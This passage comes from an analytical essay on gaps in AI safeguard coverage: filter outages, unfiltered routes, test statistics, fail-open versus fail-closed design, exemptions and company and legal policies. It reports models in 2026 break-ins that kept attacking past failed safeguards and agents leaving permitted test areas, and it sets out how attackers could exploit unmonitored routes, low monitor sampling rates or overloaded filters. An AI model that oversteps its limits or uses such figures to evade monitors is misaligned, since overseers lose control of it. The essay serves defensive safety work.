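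Frequent tests find a complete failure quickly, but they can take much longer to find a partial one. Suppose the filter has failed on one of 50 servers, and each test reaches a server at random. It takes 50 tests on average to reach the faulty server. With a test every ten minutes, that is about eight hours, and a 95% chance of finding the fault takes about a day. Testing each server directly would find the fault in the first round.

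### Matching requests served with requests examined

Test requests can reach only the routes on the list. To find an unlisted route, the developer can compare the number of requests the model answered with the number the filter examined.

In the invented service, the model's servers record 10,000,000 answers and the filter records 9,858,750 verdicts, which leaves 141,250 answers without a verdict. When engineers sort the unmatched requests by hour, they find 41,250 in one three-hour block, which suggests an outage. The other 100,000 are spread evenly over the month, which suggests that a route bypasses the filter.

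This works only if the two counts are collected independently. Suppose the developer counted requests at the gateway that passes website and app traffic to the filter. The partner route doesn't use that gateway, so its 100,000 requests would be missing from both counts, and comparing them would reveal the outage but not the partner route. The count of requests served has to come from the model's servers, because every answer passes through them.

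Totals can also agree by accident. If network errors cause the service to send 100,000 requests to the filter twice, the extra verdicts offset all those missing from the partner route. Matching each request to its verdict by a unique number avoids this.

The developer should count a request as examined only when the filter has returned a verdict and the service has acted on it. A request counts as unexamined if the service sent it to the filter but answered without waiting for the verdict. An answer also counts as unexamined if the filter read only the beginning, unless the developer reports such cases separately.

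A monitor that reads a sample needs the same comparison for each route. If it is supposed to read 5% of everything but reads nothing on a route with 1% of the traffic, its overall rate is 4.95%, which still rounds to 5%.

### Logs that stay on when blocking is off

Developers sometimes have good reasons to turn blocking off, but a separate setting should control recording, as the failure on Anthropic's contractor platforms showed. The filter can then keep classifying each request while blocking is off, and the log shows which requests the filter would have blocked.

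Each log entry should record the route, the filter's version and verdict, whether blocking was on and, if not, which setting turned it off. The entry needn't contain the conversation, so a developer that must delete customers' text after a few weeks could keep the entries for much longer. Without the text, though, nobody could check whether a verdict was right.

If the filter crashes, it cannot write a log, so the model's servers need to keep their own record. The developer can use that record later to find the requests that need review.

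Anthropic has a broader goal of this kind for its own AI development. Mowshowitz quotes its plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep central logs of all critical development activities and have AI search them for problems. He thinks the company is not close to fully achieving that and three related goals. Because the plan covers only "critical" activities, Anthropic also decides which activities belong in the total.

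### What a run of clean tests can support

Suppose a developer sends n test requests and the filter blocks every one. The true miss rate may still be above zero. If the filter misses a share q of such requests, and the tests are independent, the chance that it blocks all n is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%. With any higher miss rate, a perfect result would have been less likely than one in twenty. For small q, the chance is close to exp(−nq), which equals 5% when nq is about 3. The upper limit is therefore approximately

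3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tests the limit is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%, and if two fail, it rises to about 6.3/n, or 0.21%.

The limit applies only to the conditions of the tests. Suppose the invented service's developer sends all 3,000 requests through the main route in one hour on the first day, and the safeguard catches every one. The developer can correctly claim a miss rate below about 0.1% for that kind of request, on that route, during that hour. The claim doesn't cover the outage later in the month or the partner route.

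If the developer instead spreads the 3,000 tests evenly over the month, one goes out about every 14 minutes, and 12 or 13 of them fall in the three-hour outage. A single request through the partner route would show that something was wrong there. The most efficient plan is to start with a few tests on every route to find missing filters, then use large numbers of tests to measure small miss rates. To claim a 0.1% miss rate for each of the twelve combinations mentioned earlier, the developer would need 36,000 clean tests.

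Independent tests are also hard to achieve. Sending the same sentence 3,000 times to an unchanged filter is little more than one test of whether the filter recognises it. Variations on one template are better, but they can all succeed or fail for the same reason. Attackers also look for the kind of request that the filter misses rather than picking at random, so a low miss rate on the developer's requests doesn't limit how often attackers will succeed.

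The Frontier Model Forum notes that results depend on how closely a test resembles real use, including rate limits and the tools available. Many developers therefore give their testers at least as much access as they expect an attacker to have. This access makes a test of the filter's sensitivity more demanding, but it can weaken a test of coverage, because a tester with a special account may never use the route that ordinary contractors use.

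Outages need a separate calculation, because one outage can affect hundreds of tests. Sending requests every second instead of every 14 minutes measures an outage's length more exactly but adds little evidence about how often outages happen. By the rule of three, one month without an outage is consistent, at the 95% level, with an average of up to three a month. To support a claim of less than one a year, the developer would need about three years without an outage, with essentially the same filter throughout. Developers update their filters more often than that, so to argue that long outages won't happen, a developer has to show how quickly it would detect one.

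### The length of each gap and what happened in it

A developer should keep a record of each gap instead of only adding up the lost hours. Suppose the filter on the main route stops at 2:00 a.m. on day 12. A test request fails at 2:10 and sets off an alarm, but the engineer on duty doesn't see it until 4:20 and restores the filter at 5:00. Suppose also that the partner route opened without a filter 170 days before the month began. The developer discovers this at the end of day 30, by comparing requests served with requests examined, and connects a filter within an hour.

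| Measure | Outage on the main route | Partner route |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a person knew | 2 hours 20 minutes | 200 days |
| Time to repair after that | 40 minutes | 1 hour |
| Length within the month | 3 hours | 30 days |
| Unfiltered requests in the month | 41,250 | 100,000 |
| Expected dangerous requests among them | 0.4 | 10 |
| Most requests from one account | 300 | 9,000 |

The time to detection should run until somebody can act, not until a machine raises an alarm. If it ended at the alarm, the developer detected the outage in ten minutes, but most of the three hours passed because nobody was looking. A faster repair would have saved at most 40 minutes.

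The average repair time is 50 minutes. It was 40 minutes before the developer discovered the partner route, because any average over repaired gaps leaves out the gaps nobody has found. Stating how old each gap was when the developer found it also helps, since that shows how long undiscovered gaps might last.

A monthly report can also make a gap look shorter than it was. The partner route's gap lasted 200 days, but every monthly report would show it as 30. At the same rate of traffic, about 67 dangerous requests would have gone unfiltered over the 200 days. The developer should therefore measure a gap from when it actually began or, if the start is unknown, report the length as a minimum.

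The largest number of requests sent by any one account is a rough guide to harm that requires sustained help. An account that sent 9,000 requests in a month deserves a closer look, even if each request seems harmless.

### Reporting for each deployment

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, proposes a remedy for reports that combine routes like these. Its paper *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration rather than once per model, because a company may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms and to different classes of customer. The paper also finds that current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and omit some others, including access controls and monitoring after release.

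For the invented service, a report broken down by configuration would show 99.6% on the main route and zero on the partner route, instead of a single figure of 98.6%. This is a large improvement and takes little extra work, because the developer needs the separate figures to calculate the total anyway.

The word "major" is the weak point, because a developer that left out every configuration with less than 5% of traffic would omit the partner route, which has 1% of the requests but 9% of the dangerous ones. How many people have access and how freely they can ask open questions would be a better test than traffic alone. A report by configuration also covers only the configurations the developer knows about. Anthropic could not have listed its contractor platforms correctly in February 2026, because it had not considered them. Adding a line for traffic outside the listed configurations would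 help, because the figures would then have to add up to everything the model's servers answered.

GovAI also sketches how evaluators could combine their results into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment is adequate against different kinds of attacker. If a strong score on one safeguard could make up for the absence of another, the level would hide the same gaps as a single coverage figure. Evaluators could avoid this by basing the level on the weakest essential safeguard, but many deployments might then rate so low that the levels no longer distinguished between them.

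Standards for reporting what models can do are more developed than those for reporting coverage. In *STREAM*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out how developers should report tests of dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemistry and biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A similar standard for coverage could require developers to state, for each figure, the total it is measured against, the period, the source of the covered and total counts, and the longest gap in coverage.

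Outside assessments so far deal mostly with what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, taken largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. On risk treatment, which includes applying safeguards and checking that they keep working, the median was 21%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall.

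One of their concepts, the key control indicator, suits coverage well. It is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. The company sets a threshold for it in advance and makes that threshold stricter for more dangerous models. If a model could help with a biological weapon, for example, the policy might require a gap share below 0.01% and no gap longer than ten minutes. Without such a threshold, a company can publish a figure of 98.6% without saying whether it considers that good enough.

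Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and they warn that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. Anthropic received the highest score in the group while its contractor platforms had no filter. The score was a valid measure of the company's policy but not of its protection.

Industry guidance has the same gap. The Frontier Model Forum lists the performance of detection systems, trends in the sophistication of attacks and the success rate of interventions as examples of what developers might track after release. All three describe requests that reached a working safeguard, so a developer could track them without learning that one route to its model had no working safeguard.

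### The dispute over publishing gaps

Publishing all of this could help people evade the safeguards. If a report says that a partner route has no filter, an attacker can use that route. If it says that a monitor samples 0.2% of actions at random, an attacker can work out that there is a 90% chance that none of 50 harmful acts will be read. AI models might learn such figures too, since developers train them on text from the web. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to share enough for others to defend themselves "without creating roadmaps for malicious actors".

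In February 2026, Anthropic said it had redacted parts of a public report because some passages would have directly increased the risk of misuse and others would have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The second reason is harder for outsiders to accept when coverage figures are redacted, because an embarrassing figure is also commercially sensitive.

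Secrecy works poorly against the people who matter most, because anyone with access to the partner route could discover the missing filter by asking one forbidden question. Customers, rival developers and the public could not run that test, so they would be the last to know. Disclosure also helps other companies look for the same fault, which is one reason Anthropic gave for describing its own.

The developer has no good reason to publish the location of a gap before closing it, because an attacker could use that information directly. Soon after the repair, it can publish the gap's length, cause and traffic, which are far less useful to an attacker. It should set a deadline for publishing these details, or it could keep a gap secret indefinitely by never fixing it. The developer loses little by publishing a high random sampling rate, because nobody can tell which actions the monitor will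 read, and publishing the rate may deter people. A very low rate, or a pattern that an attacker could predict, is worth hiding, but the developer should then treat the need for secrecy as a reason to improve the monitor.

Developers can also redact too much. Before publishing its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal documents and messages. According to The Next Web, the model criticised the company for fully redacting an incident that it rated among the most informative about alignment, and argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair. A model's opinion of its own developer's report is weak evidence, as the review acknowledged, but publishing an abstract version is a sensible approach to coverage too. A developer can leave a route unnamed and still report that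 it carried about 1% of traffic and had no filter for 200 days.

An outside reviewer can check what the public version of a report leaves out. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. Anthropic again supplied the unredacted text for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its rules for managing catastrophic risks, has sections on redactions and external review.

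Such reviews can establish that a company hasn't hidden anything important that it knows. They are less suited to finding gaps the company doesn't know about, because a reviewer who reads only its documents learns only about the routes it has listed. To check coverage, the reviewer would also need permission to send test requests through routes they choose, and access to the total number of requests the model's servers answered.

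## What to do when a safeguard is down, and what AI rules require

A developer that tracks its filter's outages well will learn of them while people are still using the service. It must then cut off their access, let them continue without the filter, or choose something in between.

### Failing open and failing closed

A magnetic door lock needs electricity to hold the door shut. In a power cut it releases, so people can escape a fire, but a burglar can also walk in. A bolt that needs electricity to open stays locked in a power cut, which keeps the burglar out but can trap people inside. Software designers make the same choice for a filter when they decide whether the service releases an answer unless the filter blocks it, or only after the filter approves it.

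If a service releases every answer unless the filter blocks it, a filter crash lets everything through, so the service fails open. A service that holds each answer until the filter approves it fails closed, because a crash leaves the user with an error. Anthropic's 2025 footnote likening an outage to a universal jailbreak applies only when the service fails open, so that harmful questions get answers "rather than resulting in model error". Anthropic repeated the footnote in February 2026 but set no limit on how long such an outage may last.

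Failing closed also makes a failure easy to notice, because users complain within minutes when they get errors. If the model's servers require approval for every answer, a new route without a filter returns only errors from its first day. With this design, Anthropic's contractor platforms would have been unusable until somebody connected a filter or requested an exemption. Failing closed doesn't help if the filter keeps running but approves everything, so the developer still needs to send test requests.

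Attackers can exploit either design by overloading the filter with harmless requests. If it fails open, they can send a dangerous request while it is down. If it fails closed, the service shuts down for everyone.

Stopping suddenly can also do harm. An agent stopped while moving a company's records between databases may leave both incomplete. The developer could refuse new tasks and let running ones reach a safe stopping point, but the running tasks would go unfiltered for a few more minutes.

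### When to stop the service

Failing closed is worthwhile when the harm it prevents is greater than the value it destroys. Let d be the number of dangerous requests per hour, p the added chance that each one leads to harm because the filter is off, H the size of that harm, and V the value lost per hour by stopping. The developer should stop the service when

d × p × H > V.

V is usually smaller than the full value of the service, because many people can ask their question later.

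The invented school chat service has 50,000 insults a year, or 5.7 an hour. If half of the unfiltered insults would hurt somebody, and the developer values each hurt at $5, running without the filter does about $14 of harm an hour. If closing the service would cost its users $2,000 an hour, it should stay open, even if the estimate of harm is a hundred times too low.

Suppose a general-purpose model receives 100 dangerous requests about weapons a year, and that a successful attack would do $50 billion of harm. The service is worth $1 million an hour, but stopping it costs $300,000 an hour because most requests can wait.

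| Chance that an unfiltered dangerous request leads to an attack | Expected harm per hour without the filter | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $57,000 | Keep running |
| 1 in 1,000 | $571,000 | Stop |
| 1 in 100 | $5.7 million | Stop |

The decision depends on how large this risk is, which nobody knows. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could not base an estimate of the risk on solid real-world statistics.

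Uncertainty of this kind favours stopping, because the worst case accounts for most of the expected harm. Suppose the developer thinks the figure is very probably one in 10,000 but sees a 10% chance that it is one in 100. The expected harm is then $622,000 an hour, more than twice the cost of stopping. Even a 5% chance of the higher figure would put the expected harm above that cost.

This reasoning could be used to justify closing any service, since somebody can always imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh everything else. To prevent that, the developer needs some evidence for p, such as specialists' judgement that a particular kind of help would remove a real obstacle. It should also count the harm that stopping does, which could include deaths if hospitals rely on the model. The developer has a motive to underestimate p, because stopping loses it revenue at once, while an attack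 would mostly harm strangers. Agreeing on the numbers with somebody outside the company before an outage would reduce that temptation.

The length of an outage affects whether to close the service because, in practice, the rates of harm and lost value change over time. Dangerous requests become more frequent if people find out that the filter is off, and a user who can wait an hour may be unable to wait a week. If the rates were constant, the length wouldn't matter, because harm and lost value would both grow in proportion to time. Engineers may also reasonably try a quick restart before closing the service if the feared harm would take weeks of help from the AI, but not if a single answer could enable it.

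### Between full service and none

Dangerous requests are usually concentrated in a small part of the traffic, while the value is spread across all of it, so a developer can do better by applying the rule to each part separately.

The next table compares responses to the invented weapons case, with a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack. It assumes that:

- biology questions are 1% of traffic and of its value, but contain 95% of the dangerous requests;
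- verified users account for 60% of the value and send 5% of the dangerous requests;
- a backup filter catches 80% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others;
- a weaker model gives a tenth as much dangerous help, and its biology answers are worth half as much to users;
- holding answers back until the filter returns costs users two-thirds as much as a full stop.

| Response | Expected harm per hour | Value lost per hour | Total |
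|---|---|---|---|
| Run without a filter | $571,000 | $0 | $571,000 |
| Stop everything | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Hold answers until the filter returns | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Serve verified users only | $29,000 | $120,000 | $149,000 |
| Use a backup filter | $114,000 | $6,000 | $120,000 |
| Send biology questions to a weaker model | $83,000 | $5,000 | $88,000 |
| Refuse biology questions | $29,000 | $3,000 | $32,000 |

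Different assumptions would change the order, but here every middle course is better than either extreme.

Refusing biology questions has the lowest total because the cost falls on few people. For a hospital laboratory that relies on the model, though, it is as bad as stopping everything. This option also requires a way to recognise biology questions while the main filter is down, probably a crude one such as a word list. If people disguised half of the dangerous requests well enough to get past that check, the total would rise to about $288,000, hardly better than stopping everything.

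A temporary measure can be much stricter than a permanent one. In February 2026 Anthropic considered extending its filters to every use that might contribute to novel chemical or biological weapons. It warned of "serious costs to society" from slowing beneficial research, and was unsure whether any way of reducing the risk to a very low level would be worth its drawbacks. That concern is about refusing researchers month after month, whereas refusing them during an afternoon's outage would delay their work by only an afternoon.

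A backup filter protects nearly the whole service with little inconvenience to users, but the developer has to build it before an outage. Anthropic reported that it could train a new classifier against known attacks in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, though deploying it could take days. In one test, retraining reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but increased false alarms on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Retraining is a good response to a new jailbreak, but too slow for an outage. The developer would do better to keep the last working version of the filter on separate machines, so that the fault that stopped the new version can't affect it.

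Changing the model's instructions is quicker still. Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes a plan from October 2024 to adjust the model's prompt to reinforce its safety constraints when the company cannot patch a jailbreak at once. This hardly inconveniences users, but it offers little protection against a determined attacker, because many jailbreaks work by getting the model to disregard such constraints.

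A less capable model is a safe substitute only if it can't give the dangerous help. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it judged that the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below its threshold for weapons assistance that it could run without the new filters. A model like that could have stood in while the filters were down. Users would have received worse answers, and software written for the newer model might have stopped working. Moving all traffic at once could also overload the older model. Moving only the requests on risky subjects reduces these problems.

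Restricting the service to verified users protects against strangers who open accounts under false names, but not against a stolen access key or a dishonest employee of a verified customer. It also shuts out people who have never needed verification, such as students and users of a free version, and checking them all during the outage would take too long to help.

Holding answers until the filter returns gives full protection, as long as the filter then checks every one. This works for a company that wants 10,000 documents summarised by morning, but not in a live conversation. Clearing the backlog can also take longer than the outage itself. A filter that can handle 25% more traffic than normal needs 12 hours to catch up after a three-hour outage.

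Stopping tool use is useful when the missing safeguard is a monitor that checks an agent's actions. It isn't in the table because advice about weapons doesn't require tools. Without tools, the model can still explain how to repair a server, but it cannot log in and delete files. Customers who use agents lose most of what they pay for, though the developer could reduce that loss by letting agents read files but not change anything.

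The service should switch automatically to whichever response the developer prefers. In the previous section's invented outage, the alarm sounded after ten minutes, but the engineer did not see it for more than two hours.

### Exemptions and what replaces the filter

When a developer deliberately exempts someone from a filter, no engineer will try to repair the gap, so something else has to make up for the missing filter. Engineers call this a compensating control, and Anthropic's 2024 plan uses the term for vetting partners who need weaker safeguards. The standard Anthropic adopted for its weapons filters requires alternative controls with "equivalent levels of assurance" for trusted users. These may include vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and incident response plans.

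Vetting alone can hardly be equivalent to a filter that checks every request, because vetting only checks an organisation before it gets access. Monitoring is the one listed control that checks individual requests, so it comes closest to replacing the filter, although it works only after the fact.

The danger also grows with the number of exemptions. Suppose each exempt organisation has a 1% chance a year of losing a key to a thief. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 87%, and with 400 it is 98%. Controls that are good enough for one customer may therefore be inadequate for a large programme. In 2025 Anthropic considered it unlikely that an attacker would exploit such an exemption, and in February 2026 it called this unlikely "though not implausible". It expected to grant more exemptions over time and to need better controls to keep the exemptions from adding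 too much risk.

Exemptions also tend to last longer than they are needed. Anthropic planned to reduce the number of exceptions to its controls against model theft and to track whether it resolved those exceptions in time. Filter exemptions need the same limits and tracking. Each could have an end date, after which the filter turns back on automatically unless somebody renews the exemption.

Tests need different compensating controls because the danger comes from the model's own actions. Before the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, when it ran models without cyber filters. It now asks outside testers to have the model look for ways out of the environment before the test begins. They should do this without internet access and under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment. Testers should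 also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task often looks for another way to complete it, which may take it outside the permitted area.

The first of these checks tests the barrier that replaces the filter, and the second makes the model less likely to try to get past it. Anthropic adds that Claude should behave appropriately "when other layers fail". A model that did so reliably would be an excellent backup, but the models in the break-ins kept attacking after the other layers had failed.

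Some tests need the internet, so they can't run in a sealed environment. For these, Anthropic plans to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its permitted scope. The company is also preparing practices for partners that use Mythos 5 without cyber filters for work other than testing. These partners may work on real systems, so isolation can't protect them in the same way.

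### Anthropic's policies

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, from 2023, as an attempt to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. In it, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. In a later version, in force in 2025, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until those protections were ready.

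The most detailed requirements were in the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) deployment standard, which Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4. As Anthropic quotes it, the standard requires safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Two provisions are relevant to gaps. The company must correct any compromise promptly enough that the system as a whole does not meaningfully increase an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe, and it must specify in advance what evidence would show that the system is "within the accepted risk range".

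The first provision limits gaps in protection according to their effect, not their length. An hour without a filter could breach it if one answer were enough to cause a disaster, but a week might not if causing the disaster took months of help. The second provision allows risk to vary within a range, and neither provision requires a filter to be working at every exposure.

Anthropic interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It rejected a stricter reading, under which safeguards would have to be "100% effective against the identified threats". It argued that provisions on fixing and monitoring weaknesses would make little sense if the standard allowed no weaknesses. It also thought that the downsides of extreme measures could outweigh their benefits, and that such measures could take effort away from reducing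 other risks.

The report's one deadline applies when Anthropic learns of a change that could materially weaken its argument, including a lasting change in its safeguards or a difference between its products. A senior officer must then investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. That is reasonable for revising an assumption about attackers, but if a filter is missing, 30 days is long enough for an attacker to complete much of a project that needs weeks of help. The period begins only when Anthropic learns of the problem, so the eleven months on the contractor platforms would not have counted toward it.

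Experience since then has been mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic knew of no highly effective public jailbreak available in the previous six months or more, which was better than it had forecast. But it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers reported privately. It also described regular tests in which it sent identical requests through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform to check that all three blocked the same content, but those tests did not detect the missing filter on the contractor platforms.

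Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The safeguards should be difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent", and the word "sustainably" leaves room for short failures.

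Anthropic expects to "continuously meet" this recommendation but says it cannot guarantee that, because attackers keep adapting. The recommendation is a condition on overall risk, so a short outage does not necessarily breach it, even though "continuously" on its own sounds like a standard for every moment.

Another passage of the policy addresses lapses more directly: when Anthropic describes a safeguard in a risk report, it commits either to follow that description or to track and report noteworthy deviations. It must also make a serious effort to keep lasting changes from adding much risk, but the passage doesn't require this for temporary changes. Risk reports are due every three to six months, and the next one must discuss any noteworthy temporary changes and how they affected overall risk.

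If a filter failed for three hours, Anthropic would have to report the failure only if it considered it noteworthy, and the report could come months later. Such a rule creates a public record and some embarrassment, but it gives the engineer on duty no guidance on whether to close the service.

### OpenAI, California and the European Union

Most companies' policies have a similar aim. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of them and describes their purpose as keeping risks "at an acceptable level". The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with high capability in a dangerous field. This standard applies to overall risk, and the word "sufficiently" leaves OpenAI to judge how much downtime the standard allows.

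The wording may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI decided to hold back its largest planned training run in the meantime, which amounts to failing closed. This is easier to justify inside a company than on a public service, because most of the burden falls on the developer. Anthropic did something comparable in April, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use.

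OpenAI addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers catastrophic risks under California's law and systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around the company's oversight. OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires.

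The California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. It defines such a risk partly by the damage from a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An average describes that kind of harm badly, but the law holds developers to what their own frameworks say. If a company wrote in its framework that no filter outage would last longer than an hour, the law would require it to keep that promise, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave such figures out.

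The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who follow its safety chapter define what level of systemic risk is acceptable and apply safeguards to keep the risk within that level. As in the company policies, the standard covers the risk that remains with all the safeguards in place. The approaches are similar because the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for both laws, as GovAI notes.

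Many of these documents rely on something close to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". That context should include the safeguard's availability. An argument that assumes a working filter doesn't apply during the hours when the filter is off, so its author has to show either that those hours are harmless or that the service closes during them.

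### Total risk or a limit on every gap

People who defend standards for total risk can point out that a death caused by an outage is as bad as one caused by a request that a working filter missed. If the total risk is low enough, spending more on uptime may save fewer lives than putting the same money into a better classifier or security against theft. A strict limit on gaps could also force a useful service to close over a short failure that was very unlikely to hurt anyone. Aviation and nuclear regulators accept some lapses for similar reasons.

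The opposing view is that nobody can check whether the total is low. When the harm has never happened, the estimate depends on guesses about how many people want to cause it and how much a model would help them. A developer can measure the length of a gap, and a limit on that length also prevents the developer from offsetting a bad month with eleven good ones.

The two standards differ most when the estimate is wrong. Suppose a developer receives 100 dangerous requests a year and believes that one unfiltered request in 100,000 would lead to a catastrophe. A 30-day gap would let through about eight of them, for a risk of roughly 0.008%, which the developer might accept. If the true figure is one in 100, the risk is about 8%. A one-hour limit on gaps would keep the risk from a single gap to about 0.01% even then. The limit prevents very little harm if the developer's estimate is right. Its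 value is in protecting against a bad estimate, which is likely for weapons assistance.

This argument doesn't extend to ordinary content rules. A developer can count the insults that got through last month and correct its estimate before much harm has accumulated, so total harm is a good enough standard. For the gravest harms, the developer may have no chance to correct the estimate, so the case for limiting every gap is much stronger.

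The limit has drawbacks. Choosing the number of minutes depends partly on the same uncertain estimates, although even a crude limit would rule out an eleven-month gap. The developer must also check every route at least as often as the limit requires, since it can't close a gap it hasn't found. More frequent checks cause more false alarms. If one false alarm a week closed the invented service for ten minutes, users would lose about $2.6 million of value a year. A developer could reduce that loss by switching to a backup filter instead of closing the service.
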